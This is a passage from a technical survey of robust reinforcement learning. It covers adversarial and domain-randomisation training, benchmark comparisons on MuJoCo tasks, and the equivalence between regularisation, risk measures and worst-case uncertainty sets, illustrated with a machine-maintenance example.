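Several assumptions remove this obstacle, and *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) brings them together for problems with multiple learners. The *fail-state* assumption, made for total variation sets, requires the worst states to have no reward and no way out. If a flood ended the business for good, there would be no valves to learn about. The robust value would be 5.3, and the owner could calculate it without ever seeing a flood.

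*Support inclusion* instead forbids the adversary to use any transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. KL and chi-square sets satisfy this condition automatically, but the modeller has to impose it on total variation sets. The condition still allows transitions that are nearly impossible under the nominal model. If floods have a nominal probability of one in a million per day, a KL radius of about 1.1 lets the adversary raise that probability to 0.1. Under the nominal model, the owner would still wait a million days on average for each flood.

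The third assumption therefore limits how much more often the agent reaches any state under the worst-case kernel than under the nominal one. The 2026 paper calls this *robust-to-nominal concentrability*. In the flood example, the daily probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000, and the amount of data needed grows with a ratio of this kind. The assumption makes learning possible in principle, but whether learning is practical depends on the size of the limit, which the learner usually doesn't know beforehand.

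*ORVIT* gives sample bounds for online learning with chi-square and KL sets. Its chi-square bound grows linearly with the radius. This bound matches the 2023 simulator rate of Shi and colleagues except for one extra factor of the horizon, which *ORVIT* attributes to transition probabilities that may change from step to step. The simulator rate has since improved for small radii, so the gap between the two is now wider in that range. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* leaves learning without a simulator as an open problem for the long-run average reward.

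## Training robust policies with neural networks and simulators

Most sample bounds for robust learning grow with the number of states, and a robot has far too many states to list. Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, is a common test problem. Its state consists of 27 positions and velocities, so dividing each into only ten levels gives $10^{27}$ states. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by training neural networks to predict values and choose actions, so that experience in one state also improves the predictions for similar ones. But a robust update also requires the worst permitted next-state distribution, which a simulator doesn't supply.

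Each call to a simulator returns one next state, without the alternatives or their probabilities. The simulated physics is also often deterministic. A KL or chi-square set around a deterministic model contains only that model, while a total variation set lets the adversary move the robot to any position. Engineers therefore tend to describe the uncertainty with a few physical parameters, such as the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor, and give each one a range. The simulator can run any combination of these values. But the torso has the same mass in every state, so the resulting set isn't rectangular, and finding a policy's worst kernel may require trying every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters give 1,000 combinations to test for each policy, and training changes the policy many thousands of times.

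Practical methods therefore give up part of the max-min problem, and they differ in which part they keep.

### Approximating the robust update

In 2014 Tamar, Mannor and Xu kept the robust Bellman operator but replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of a few features. Each round applies the robust update and then projects the result onto the values that the features can represent. The update shrinks the largest error in any state, but the projection only keeps an average error from growing, so the two together may not converge. Convergence is guaranteed if every permitted kernel makes each transition less than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in the process that supplies the samples. At $\gamma=0.9$ that limit is 1.11, so doubling the machine's breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.2 exceeds it. The method keeps the full max-min problem for a rectangular set, but its convergence guarantee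 covers only mild uncertainty.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) also approximates the adversary. Like the policy gradient method DRPG, it represents the worst-case kernel as an exponential tilt with a few adjustable parameters, which here are weights on features of the next state. The policy then takes a step small enough that the old worst-case kernel still approximates the new one reasonably well. The problem also includes a constraint, such as requiring a drone to return before its battery runs out. The kernel that is worst for the reward may not be worst for the constraint, so the method considers a separate worst-case kernel for each. It keeps the max-min problem, but the adversary can use only tilts that the features can express.

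EWoK approximates the worst-case kernel for a KL set by resampling next states towards low value, but it needs a nominal model with some randomness. Wang and colleagues therefore added noise to their test problems. In Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and between 0 and 0.1 in testing. In testing, they also varied the pole's length from 0.25 to 5 (nominally 0.5), the cart's mass from 0.25 to 5 (nominally 1) and gravity from 0.1 to 30 (nominally 9.8). They trained with 40 random seeds for one learning algorithm and 20 for another, and tested each agent for 30 episodes in every setting.

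Away from the nominal setting, EWoK scored higher than both the ordinary algorithms and agents trained on varied parameters. The second result is surprising because those agents had trained on the kind of change used in the test and EWoK had not. On three tasks with a simulated walking robot, using five or ten seeds, EWoK generally did better than the ordinary algorithm under changed conditions, though it scored lower in the running task under the nominal model. EWoK increased training time with one of the algorithms from about five hours to six because it drew ten next states for every step.

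### The worst of several simulators

A user with a few simulators, each with different parameters, can run all of them for one step from the same state and learn from the worst result. If simulator $k$ leads to state $s'_k$, the target for the value of action $a$ is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_k v(s'_k).$$

Mankowitz and coauthors trained simulated robots this way. The minimum over a short list of simulators is easy to compute, so the method needs neither a radius nor a dual formula. However, the method takes a new minimum at every step, so the adversary can switch simulators during an episode.

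Suppose the machine's owner has two simulators. In one, a serviced machine breaks down with probability 0.04 and repairs always work. In the other, it breaks down with probability 0.02 but half of all repairs fail. The policy of always servicing is worth 70.3 in the first and 71.1 in the second. Taking the minimum at each step combines the first simulator's breakdowns with the second's repairs and gives 62.8, as a rectangular set would.

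Sun and colleagues also object that a constrained version, which Mankowitz and coauthors published in 2020, is not guaranteed to converge because it estimates worst-case values but improves the policy with a non-robust step.

Comparing complete episodes avoids mixing the simulators, because each episode comes from one set of parameters. EPOpt, a baseline in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), optimises the policy's performance on the worst few episodes it collects. But an episode can also go badly by chance, and EPOpt doesn't distinguish that from unfavourable simulator parameters.

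### Training against a second agent

Instead of searching for the worst kernel, one can train a second neural network to produce it. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and coauthors introduced in 2017. As *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library with a benchmark, describes it, the adversary applies bounded forces to the robot and learns to minimise its return. Training alternates between two blocks:

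1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary pushes the foot in two directions. Every push changes where the robot ends up, so a rule for choosing pushes defines a transition kernel. RARL keeps the two-player form of the max-min problem and doesn't require known transition probabilities. However, it doesn't guarantee that the adversary is the worst one possible, because a network trained by gradient steps may learn only a mediocre attack, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

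Tessler and coauthors (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions instead. In one of their models, the robot carries out the mixture

$$\alpha a+(1-\alpha)\bar a,$$

where $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ is the adversary's and $\alpha$ sets how much influence the agent has. This suits a robot with imprecise motors. The adversary's influence is limited by design, but so are the errors that it can represent. In the machine example, every policy is worth between 75.0 and 75.2 under the nominal model. An adversary that can only swap running for servicing, or the reverse, can't push the value below 75.0, although the machine could be worth 54.2 if its true breakdown rate were 0.2.

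Max-min TD3 (M2TD3; Tanabe et al., 2022) stays closer to the original problem. It builds on TD3, an ordinary algorithm for continuous actions, by adding the simulator's parameters, such as masses and frictions, to the inputs of the value network. The adversary adjusts these parameters to lower the estimated value, while the agent adjusts its actions to raise it. Because the adversary can use the full range of parameters, M2TD3 is a fair test of what max-min training adds.

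### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation has no adversary. It draws new parameters from their ranges at the start of each episode, usually with uniform probability, and trains an ordinary algorithm on whatever comes up. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R(\pi,P)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the random choice of kernel. The method keeps the uncertainty set but replaces the minimum with an average, so it offers no worst-case guarantee.

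In the machine example, suppose the breakdown probability is uniform between 0 and 0.2 for running and between 0 and 0.04 for servicing. Always running is then worth 75.9 on average, and always servicing 75.1. Domain randomisation would therefore choose running, although servicing has by far the better worst case. The nominal model also chooses running, but by a smaller margin. Averaging over the range favours running because its value is a curved function of the breakdown probability.

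On the other hand, domain randomisation keeps the parameters fixed throughout an episode, as they would be in a real robot, so the agent doesn't train for unrealistic changes such as a torso whose mass varies at every step. It is also simple to run and has worked in real applications, including OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. As *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes, the results depend on the parameter ranges that the user chooses.

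Other methods optimise something between the average and the minimum return across models. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train with a collection of simulated models and give more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. The weights follow the exponential tilt, and a *temperature* controls how strongly they favour bad models. For example, suppose running leads to a breakdown with probability 0 in one model and 0.2 in another, and servicing does so with probability 0 and 0.04. With equal weights, running is worth 77.1 and servicing 75.1. With a temperature of 20, each policy's weights are proportional to $e^{-R/20}$, where $R$ is its return in the model, and running is worth 58.5 and servicing 74.0. A very high temperature gives domain randomisation, and a temperature near zero gives the return in the worst model.

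### Do the robust methods beat domain randomisation?

The most direct comparison comes from Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. They trained five kinds of agent on five MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds and five million steps of training for each. Ordinary TD3 trained only at the reference parameters. The test then varied three parameters at once:

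| Task | Parameters and ranges | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3; front left leg mass 0.01–3; front right leg mass 0.01–3 | 0.33; 0.04; 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4; torso mass 0.1–7; back thigh mass 0.1–3 | 0.4; 6.36; 1.53 |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3; torso mass 0.1–3; thigh mass 0.1–4 | 1.00; 3.53; 3.93 |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass 0.1–16; right foot mass 0.1–5; left thigh mass 0.1–8 | 8.32; 1.77; 4.53 |
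| Walker | Friction 0.1–4; torso mass 0.1–5; thigh mass 0.1–6 | 0.7; 3.53; 3.93 |

These ranges are so wide that one of Ant's legs can have 75 times its usual mass, and Hopper's range excludes the reference torso mass. Each agent ran five episodes at every point of a grid over the ranges. Each cell below gives the score at the worst grid point, followed by the average over the grid. NR-MDP is the model of Tessler and coauthors in which the adversary's action mixes with the agent's.

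| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 960 / 4,651 | −745 / 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1,389 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 48,318 / 92,972 |
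| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 360 / 2,493 | 16 / 1,501 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score on four of the five tasks, and domain randomisation has the best average score on all five, as their objectives would lead one to expect. The worst-case advantage is clear only on Ant, where M2TD3 leads by 2,303 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. On Walker its lead is less than two standard errors, and on the other three tasks the scores vary so much between seeds that neither method is clearly ahead. Domain randomisation's advantage on average is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

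RARL has a better worst case than domain randomisation on Ant and HumanoidStandup but a worse one on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, where its average is even below that of ordinary TD3. (The paper's text reverses the worst-case comparison.) Someone who can vary the simulator's parameters would therefore do better to start with domain randomisation than with RARL, and try M2TD3 if the worst case matters most.

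Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues argue in a companion paper, *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), that letting an adversary change the parameters completely from one step to the next, as RARL and M2TD3 do, makes agents too cautious. A pendulum's rod may wear down gradually, but it doesn't change length many times a second. The paper's method limits how far the adversary can move the parameters at each step. With each parameter's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.001, so the adversary needs 1,000 steps, the length of an episode, to cross a full range.

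To test the finished agents, they trained a new adversary against each one for five million steps under the same limit. They repeated the test with fixed parameters, this time on a stated grid of 1,000 points. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, rescaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Agent | Slowly changing parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
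|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL with the limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 with the limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Domain randomisation beats M2TD3 here even against an adversary, if the adversary can only change the parameters slowly. Limiting the adversary during training helps much more. M2TD3 with the limit scores highest in all three columns, including the average that domain randomisation optimises directly. The paper's claim that its methods outperform domain randomisation holds for M2TD3 with the limit, but RARL with the limit only matches domain randomisation under slow changes.

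The overall scores also obscure a poor result on Ant, where M2TD3 with the limit scores −0.06 in the worst fixed setting and so loses the entire gain that ordinary M2TD3 made there. The rescaling exaggerates differences on tasks where TD3 and M2TD3 are close. The figures for the unlimited methods with fixed parameters are the same as in *RRLS*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

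*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, offers more than sixty tasks with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. The paper tests four robust algorithms, one of which, OMPO, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity swung between its normal strength and twice that strength. It doesn't test domain randomisation, so its results don't show how the robust algorithms compare with it. *RobustRLlib* includes both RARL and domain randomisation.

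Newer methods reportedly outperform older ones, but these results come from the methods' own developers. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher scores than domain randomisation and M2TD3 in most environments, although its agent trains at one fixed set of parameters. It suggests that the method works because it generates episodes that are difficult but still plausible. Kim and Sreenath likewise report that their weighted training outperforms robust baselines. Shared benchmarks could check these results, but the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes two of them, *RRLS* and *Robust Gymnasium*, as relatively young libraries with limited adoption.

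### How training fails

An adversary can be too strong for the agent to learn anything. If it can knock a robot over at the first step whatever the robot does, all policies score the same and the agent has no way to tell which changes are improvements. According to *Taming the Adversary*, an adversary that learns faster than the agent may also apply overly aggressive disturbances and make training unstable. The sign of too strong an adversary is a return that stays flat while an agent trained without one improves in the same simulator. In the *RRLS* experiments on Walker, TD3 and domain randomisation improved steeply early on, while RARL learned much later and stabilised only towards the end of the five million steps.

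A smaller force limit helps, and researchers can raise it as the agent improves. Others have added stability conditions from control theory, but these require extra tuning and computation. Domain randomisation can also be slow, because one policy has to work in very different environments. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) found that domain randomisation converged more slowly than a method with an adversarial uncertainty set on standing and walking tasks for a four-legged robot.

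Two agents can also chase each other without settling, as the machine's owner and the adversary did when each kept responding to the other's last choice. Small gradient steps don't prevent this. Suppose the return is $xy$, the agent chooses $x$ to raise it, and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. The only balance is at $x=y=0$. If both take steps of size $\eta$ at once,

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x,$$

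the squared distance from the balance grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ each time. With $\eta=0.1$, the pair spirals outwards and doubles its distance about every 139 steps. If the two take turns, as in RARL, they circle the balance at a roughly constant distance instead.

Cycling can be hard to notice because the agent may do well against its current adversary throughout. A simple check is to save earlier adversaries and retest the agent against them. Zouitine and colleagues warn in *RRLS* of a related problem, in which training stops where neither player gains from a small change but one would gain from a larger change. Training against a population of adversaries reduces this risk and exposes the agent to more than one kind of attack.

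An agent may also be robust only to the disturbances it was trained against, so testing it only against those can make it look more robust than it is. On HalfCheetah, the NR-MDP agent scored 10,990 against its training adversary, which interfered with its actions, but −819 with the worst combination of masses and friction. On Walker, the two scores were 5,170 and 16. In all five tasks, its worst score under changed masses and friction was below that of ordinary TD3.

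Test results also depend on the type of disturbance. Gu and colleagues used a language model as an adversary to alter observations in the Ant task, and this reduced performance more than random noise from the same range. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

Robustness sometimes carries over to disturbances that were not in the training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied domain randomisation to language models that use software tools. In a model with three billion parameters, training with disturbed rewards, among other disturbances, reduced the performance loss they caused by 11.9 percentage points, or about a quarter. It also reduced the loss from runtime errors, which had not occurred in training, by 8.4 points, also about a quarter. The authors attribute this to the agents having learned to retry more persistently, which helps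 with many kinds of failure. Training did not improve the agents' ability to distinguish between tools with the same name, probably because that depends on the model's ability rather than the mix of training examples.

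## Using regularisation or risk measures in place of an adversary

Training an adversary takes time and can fail. For some uncertainty sets it is also unnecessary, because a formula gives the most the adversary can lower the ordinary objective, and one can subtract that amount directly. For a chi-square set with a small enough radius, for example, the worst-case mean is the nominal mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Adding a penalty to an objective is called *regularisation*. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this to stabilise training or encourage exploration, so they may be solving a robust problem without anyone having chosen its uncertainty set.

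### Penalties on the policy

The connection is simplest when the kernel is known and only the rewards are uncertain. A common penalty is the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_0$. (Training language models on human feedback uses it too.) In a single state, the penalised objective is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Now drop the penalty and let an adversary lower the reward of each action by $\Delta(a)$, where a negative $\Delta(a)$ raises it, subject to

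$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 1 .$$

For any policy and any permitted $\Delta$,

$$\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\le\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 0 .$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore lower the expected reward by at most the penalty. It reaches this limit with $\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, so the two objectives are equal for every policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set from convex duality, which rewrites a convex penalty as a maximum over reward changes. It does the same for a wider family of divergences. The result extends to many steps because, under a known kernel, the return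 is linear in the rewards.

On the last day of the business, only today's reward counts. Running the machine earns 10 and servicing it earns 8. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that chooses each action with equal probability, the best penalised policy runs the machine with probability 0.88, and the objective is 9.43. The adversary lowers the reward for running by 0.57 and raises the reward for servicing by 1.43, so both actions are worth 9.43 and the owner gains nothing by changing the probabilities. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the optimal KL-penalised policy always leaves the agent indifferent in this way.

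The adversary can't lower every reward in a state by the same amount, because the sum in the constraint would then exceed 1. It can lower the reward of a single action by at most $\frac1\beta\ln\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}$. With $\beta = 1$, this limit is 0.69 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time and 4.6 for one that it takes 1% of the time. The penalty therefore protects most against overrated actions that the reference policy rarely takes, and not at all against a state in which every action is overrated equally.

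Other penalties correspond to other uncertainty sets. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that regularised MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. If the vector of reward errors in a state can have any direction and a length of up to $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\lVert\pi\rVert_2$, because the worst error vector points in the opposite direction to the policy's vector of action probabilities. The penalty is $\alpha$ for a policy that always takes the same action and about $0.71\alpha$ for one that splits evenly between two actions. This set does allow every reward in a state to fall at once.

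An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random, differs from a KL penalty against a uniform reference only by a constant. Both have the same best policy but give different guarantees. On the machine's last day, the objective with the bonus is 10.13, which is more than the owner could earn with any policy, so the implied set can't contain the nominal rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) therefore concludes that maximum entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this odd conclusion to the missing constant. With the KL penalty, the set contains the nominal rewards, and a stronger penalty enlarges it.

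The set in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem also depends on the policy, as do the sets for entropy and KL in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023). This makes the equivalence less informative, because one can rewrite almost any penalty as a worst case over rewards if the set may change with the policy. The KL set above is the same for every policy, so it defines a genuine max-min problem.

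Converting a robust problem into a maximum entropy one is harder. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function with which maximum entropy learning produces a policy robust to that set. However, this reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so computing it requires solving the robust problem first.

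### What uncertain transitions add

An error in a reward has the same effect on the return whatever happens next. The effect of an error in a transition probability depends on how much the next states differ in value, so the penalty must depend on the value function as well. Derman and colleagues call the result a *twice regularised* MDP. For a set that allows errors of length up to $\rho$ in the transition probabilities of a state, the penalty is $\gamma\rho\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi\rVert$.

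*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) points out a flaw in this formula. The set doesn't require the errors to sum to zero, so it contains "kernels" whose probabilities don't sum to 1. In the three-state example with values 10, 5 and 0, an $L_1$ radius of 0.4 lets the adversary remove 0.4 of probability from the best state without adding it to another. The mean falls from 6.5 to 2.5, although the true worst case is 4.5. For the machine, with an $L_1$ radius of 0.04 for servicing and certain repairs, the penalty gives always servicing a value of 55.4 instead of 70.3. The missing probability acts like a chance that the business closes, so paying the owner a fixed sum every day would increase the penalty without changing the risk.

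Requiring the errors to sum to zero replaces the size of the value function with its spread. For an sa-rectangular set, Kumar and colleagues' update is

$$\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-\gamma\rho_{sa}\,\kappa(v)\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the nominal kernel and $\kappa(v)$ depends on the distance. For $L_1$ it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For a Euclidean ball it is $\sqrt{\sum_s (v(s)-\text{mean})^2}$, which weights all states equally, while the chi-square penalty weights them by their nominal probabilities.

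At the machine's robust values, a working machine is worth 27.0 more than a broken one, so $\kappa(v)$ is 13.5. The $L_1$ radii are 0.2 for running and 0.04 for servicing, and the penalties are 2.43 and 0.49. Both actions have a nominal value of 70.8, which the penalties reduce to 68.4 for running and 70.3 for servicing, the same values that the explicit worst case gives.

If the actions in a state share one $L_1$ radius, the best policy divides its probability equally among the few best actions. With other $L_p$ distances, the policy gives better actions more probability, but it generally still gives none to actions below a threshold. An entropy bonus, by contrast, gives every action some probability.

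Both formulas hold only for small radii. Kumar and colleagues need the radius to be small enough that no probability turns negative, and they handle impossible transitions by excluding them from the set. Derman and colleagues need a Euclidean radius below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$ for their update to be a contraction, which is 0.011 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$. They also impose a second limit and say its meaning is unclear. It works out to the smallest nominal transition probability in the state, so a single impossible transition reduces the permitted radius to zero, and most grid worlds have many such transitions.

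Using the penalty saves a lot of computation, but how much depends on the method it is compared with. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to evaluate a policy with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit minimisation at every update. The specialised methods of Ho and colleagues would probably close most of that gap. With neural networks on three simple control tasks, a learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with the penalty, 7.6 with the minimisation and 0.25 without robustness. The two robust agents performed about equally well in most tests with changed physics.

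### Entropy bonuses and changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, some of which still reached the goal.

Their theorem about such changes gives a lower bound rather than an equality, and it requires training on a different reward. For episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards, the new reward is $\frac1T\ln r$ plus the entropy of the next state. Ignoring the entropy terms, the lower bound for a known sequence of rewards is $T$ times their geometric mean. For nine days that earn 10 and one that earns 0.1, the bound is about 63, while the total is about 90. The machine's breakdown cost of 20 would make the reward negative, so its logarithm would be undefined.

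The total budget for the permitted changes is at least $T$ times the average entropy of the learned policy, and the adversary may use most of it in a few states. The user learns the size of the budget only after training, but can enlarge it by increasing the entropy bonus. The experiments showed robustness only when this bonus was relatively large.

### Wasserstein sets

For a Wasserstein set around the next-state distribution, the natural penalty is the radius times the steepest slope of the value function. This product is the exact damage in the three-state example, but in general it is only an upper limit, because there may be too little probability where the slope is steepest. (Wasserstein DPO, a method for training on preferences, uses a gradient penalty for a similar reason.)

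Derman and Mannor prove a related result for their Wasserstein ball of distributions over kernels. If $\hat P_1,\dots,\hat P_n$ are the kernels estimated from $n$ episodes, the worst-case value of a policy satisfies

$$v_{\text{worst}}(s)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_{\hat P_i}(s)-\kappa\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the radius. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the policy and has no explicit formula. It is at most a constant times $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. For the machine this expression is 1,800, so if the constant is 1, even a radius of 0.01 costs up to 18.

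Using the limit in place of $\kappa$ subtracts the same amount from every policy. This makes the forecast safer but doesn't change the ranking of the policies, so the owner would still choose the same one. Computing the average also requires evaluating each policy under every estimated kernel.

### Risk aversion as doubt about probabilities

Doubt about the probabilities and dislike of bad luck are different motives, but they often lead to the same calculation. For an adversary who pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence, as in the dual for KL sets,

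$$\min_p\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\bar p)\Big]=-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

The right side is the *entropic risk measure*, the guaranteed amount that someone with the exponential utility function $-e^{-x/\lambda}$ would accept in place of the gamble. In the three-state example with $\lambda=10$, both sides are 5.69. A risk-neutral person facing the adversary and a risk-averse person who trusts the probabilities would therefore value the gamble equally.

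*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now a fraction, is the mean of the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. It equals the worst case over all distributions with

$$p(s')\le\frac{\bar p(s')}{\lambda}\qquad\text{for every } s'.$$

The adversary minimises the mean by raising the worst state's probability to its cap, then the next worst state's, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. At $\lambda=0.5$, each state's cap is twice its nominal probability. The worst-case distribution in the example is therefore (0, 0.6, 0.4), and its mean is 3, the same as the mean of the worst half of the nominal outcomes.

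Doubling the machine's breakdown probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02 gives 0.2 and 0.04, the upper ends of the original ranges. An owner who knows the nominal probabilities exactly, but considers only the worse half of each night's outcomes, therefore gets the robust values of 54.2 and 70.3 and services the machine.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that a hard KL limit also corresponds to a risk measure, with a KL ball of radius $-\ln\lambda$ giving the *entropic value at risk* at level $\lambda$. The radius of 0.084 used for the three-state example corresponds to a level of 92%.

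### Risk at each step or in total

The owner in the machine example applied CVaR every night. Most people who worry about risk care about the total return instead, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose that on each of 100 days a breakdown occurs independently with probability 0.1. The worst half of these periods average 12.4 breakdowns. Applying CVaR each day doubles the daily probability to 0.2, which gives 20 breakdowns.

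When CVaR applies to the total, the adversary can at most double the probability of a whole sequence of days. It can't double the breakdown probability every day, because a sequence with many breakdowns would then become far more than twice as likely. The cap therefore links the adversary's choices across days and states, and those choices may depend on the history. The uncertainty set isn't rectangular, so ordinary dynamic programming over the states no longer works. Entropic value at risk behaves similarly, with one KL budget for the whole sequence.

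Applying the risk measure at each step gives an sa-rectangular set and restores dynamic programming, but the result then depends on whether the uncertainty is resolved all at once or in stages. Suppose the owner loses 20 with probability 1/4. If a single draw decides the outcome, CVaR at $\lambda=0.5$ is a loss of 10. If the owner instead loses only when two successive fair coin tosses both land tails, the probability is the same, but the stepwise method gives a loss of 20 because the worse half of each toss is tails.

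The entropic risk measure avoids this problem. When rewards are undiscounted, applying it at each step gives the same value as applying it to the total reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that, under fairly general assumptions, no other stepwise risk measure has this property except its two limits, the expectation and the worst case. With discounting, the two values match only if the risk parameter changes over time.

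Achab and Neu (2021) propose an intermediate method in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*. It stores two numbers for each state-action pair, the mean of the worst fraction of returns and the mean of the rest. Each update combines these numbers across the next states and splits the result again. In the coin example, this gives the correct loss of 10, though in general two numbers can't describe the whole distribution. Achab and Neu show that the method solves a robust MDP in which each state has a worst-case and a best-case version, and whose uncertainty set is not rectangular in any of the usual senses.

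### What each method protects against

| Method | Errors or changes covered | Relation to the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the policy | Rewards, within the exponential constraint | Exact |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards, in a set that depends on the policy and may exclude the nominal ones | Exact |
| Entropy bonus with the logarithmic reward | Kernels, within a budget that depends on the policy's entropy | Lower bound |
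| Penalty on the size of the values | Kernels whose probabilities need not sum to 1 | Exact for small radii |
| Penalty on the spread of the values | Proper kernels in an $L_p$ ball | Exact for small radii |
| Derman and Mannor's constant penalty | Distributions over kernels in a Wasserstein ball | Lower bound |
| Entropic risk at each step | Any next-state distribution that adds no new states, at a price per unit of KL | Exact |
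| CVaR at each step | Next-state probabilities up to $1/\lambda$ times nominal | Exact |
| CVaR of the total return | Probabilities of whole sequences up to $1/\lambda$ times nominal | Exact, but not rectangular |

A user who can't state the implied set doesn't know what the policy is protected against. Suppose the machine's owner worries about breakdown probabilities but adds a KL penalty on the policy, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that runs or services the machine with equal probability. Running and servicing are almost equally good under the nominal kernel, so the penalised policy runs the machine about half the time. If the breakdown probabilities can double, this policy's worst-case value is 61.7, compared with 54.2 for always running and 70.3 for always servicing. It falls well short of always servicing because the penalty doesn't depend on which breakdown probability is more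 uncertain.

The even split would be right for a different uncertainty set, one in which the adversary could add a total of 0.1 to the two breakdown probabilities, divided between them in any way. The even split would then guarantee 63.9, compared with 54.2 for always running and 52.7 for always servicing.

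## Checking whether a robust policy is worth its cost

One can test a robust policy by computing its return under several transition kernels and comparing the results with those of simpler policies. The same test applies whether the policy comes from an explicit adversary, a penalty or a risk measure. It usually takes much less work than finding the policy, and it can show that the robust policy is unnecessary or that the uncertainty set is badly chosen.

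### Three returns at several radii

The owner needs three numbers for each policy: its return under the nominal model, its robust value, and its average return on kernels not used in planning. Compared with the ordinary policy, the robust policy's loss is the drop in nominal return, and its gain is the rise in robust value. The gain is meaningful only if both policies' worst cases come from the same uncertainty set.

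To compute the third number, the owner can estimate a kernel from records set aside beforehand, or draw kernels at random from the plausible range. If the records set aside come from the same period as the rest, the owner can detect only sampling error. An owner who worries about wear should set aside the most recent year, and a hospital group could set aside a whole hospital to check for differences between hospitals.

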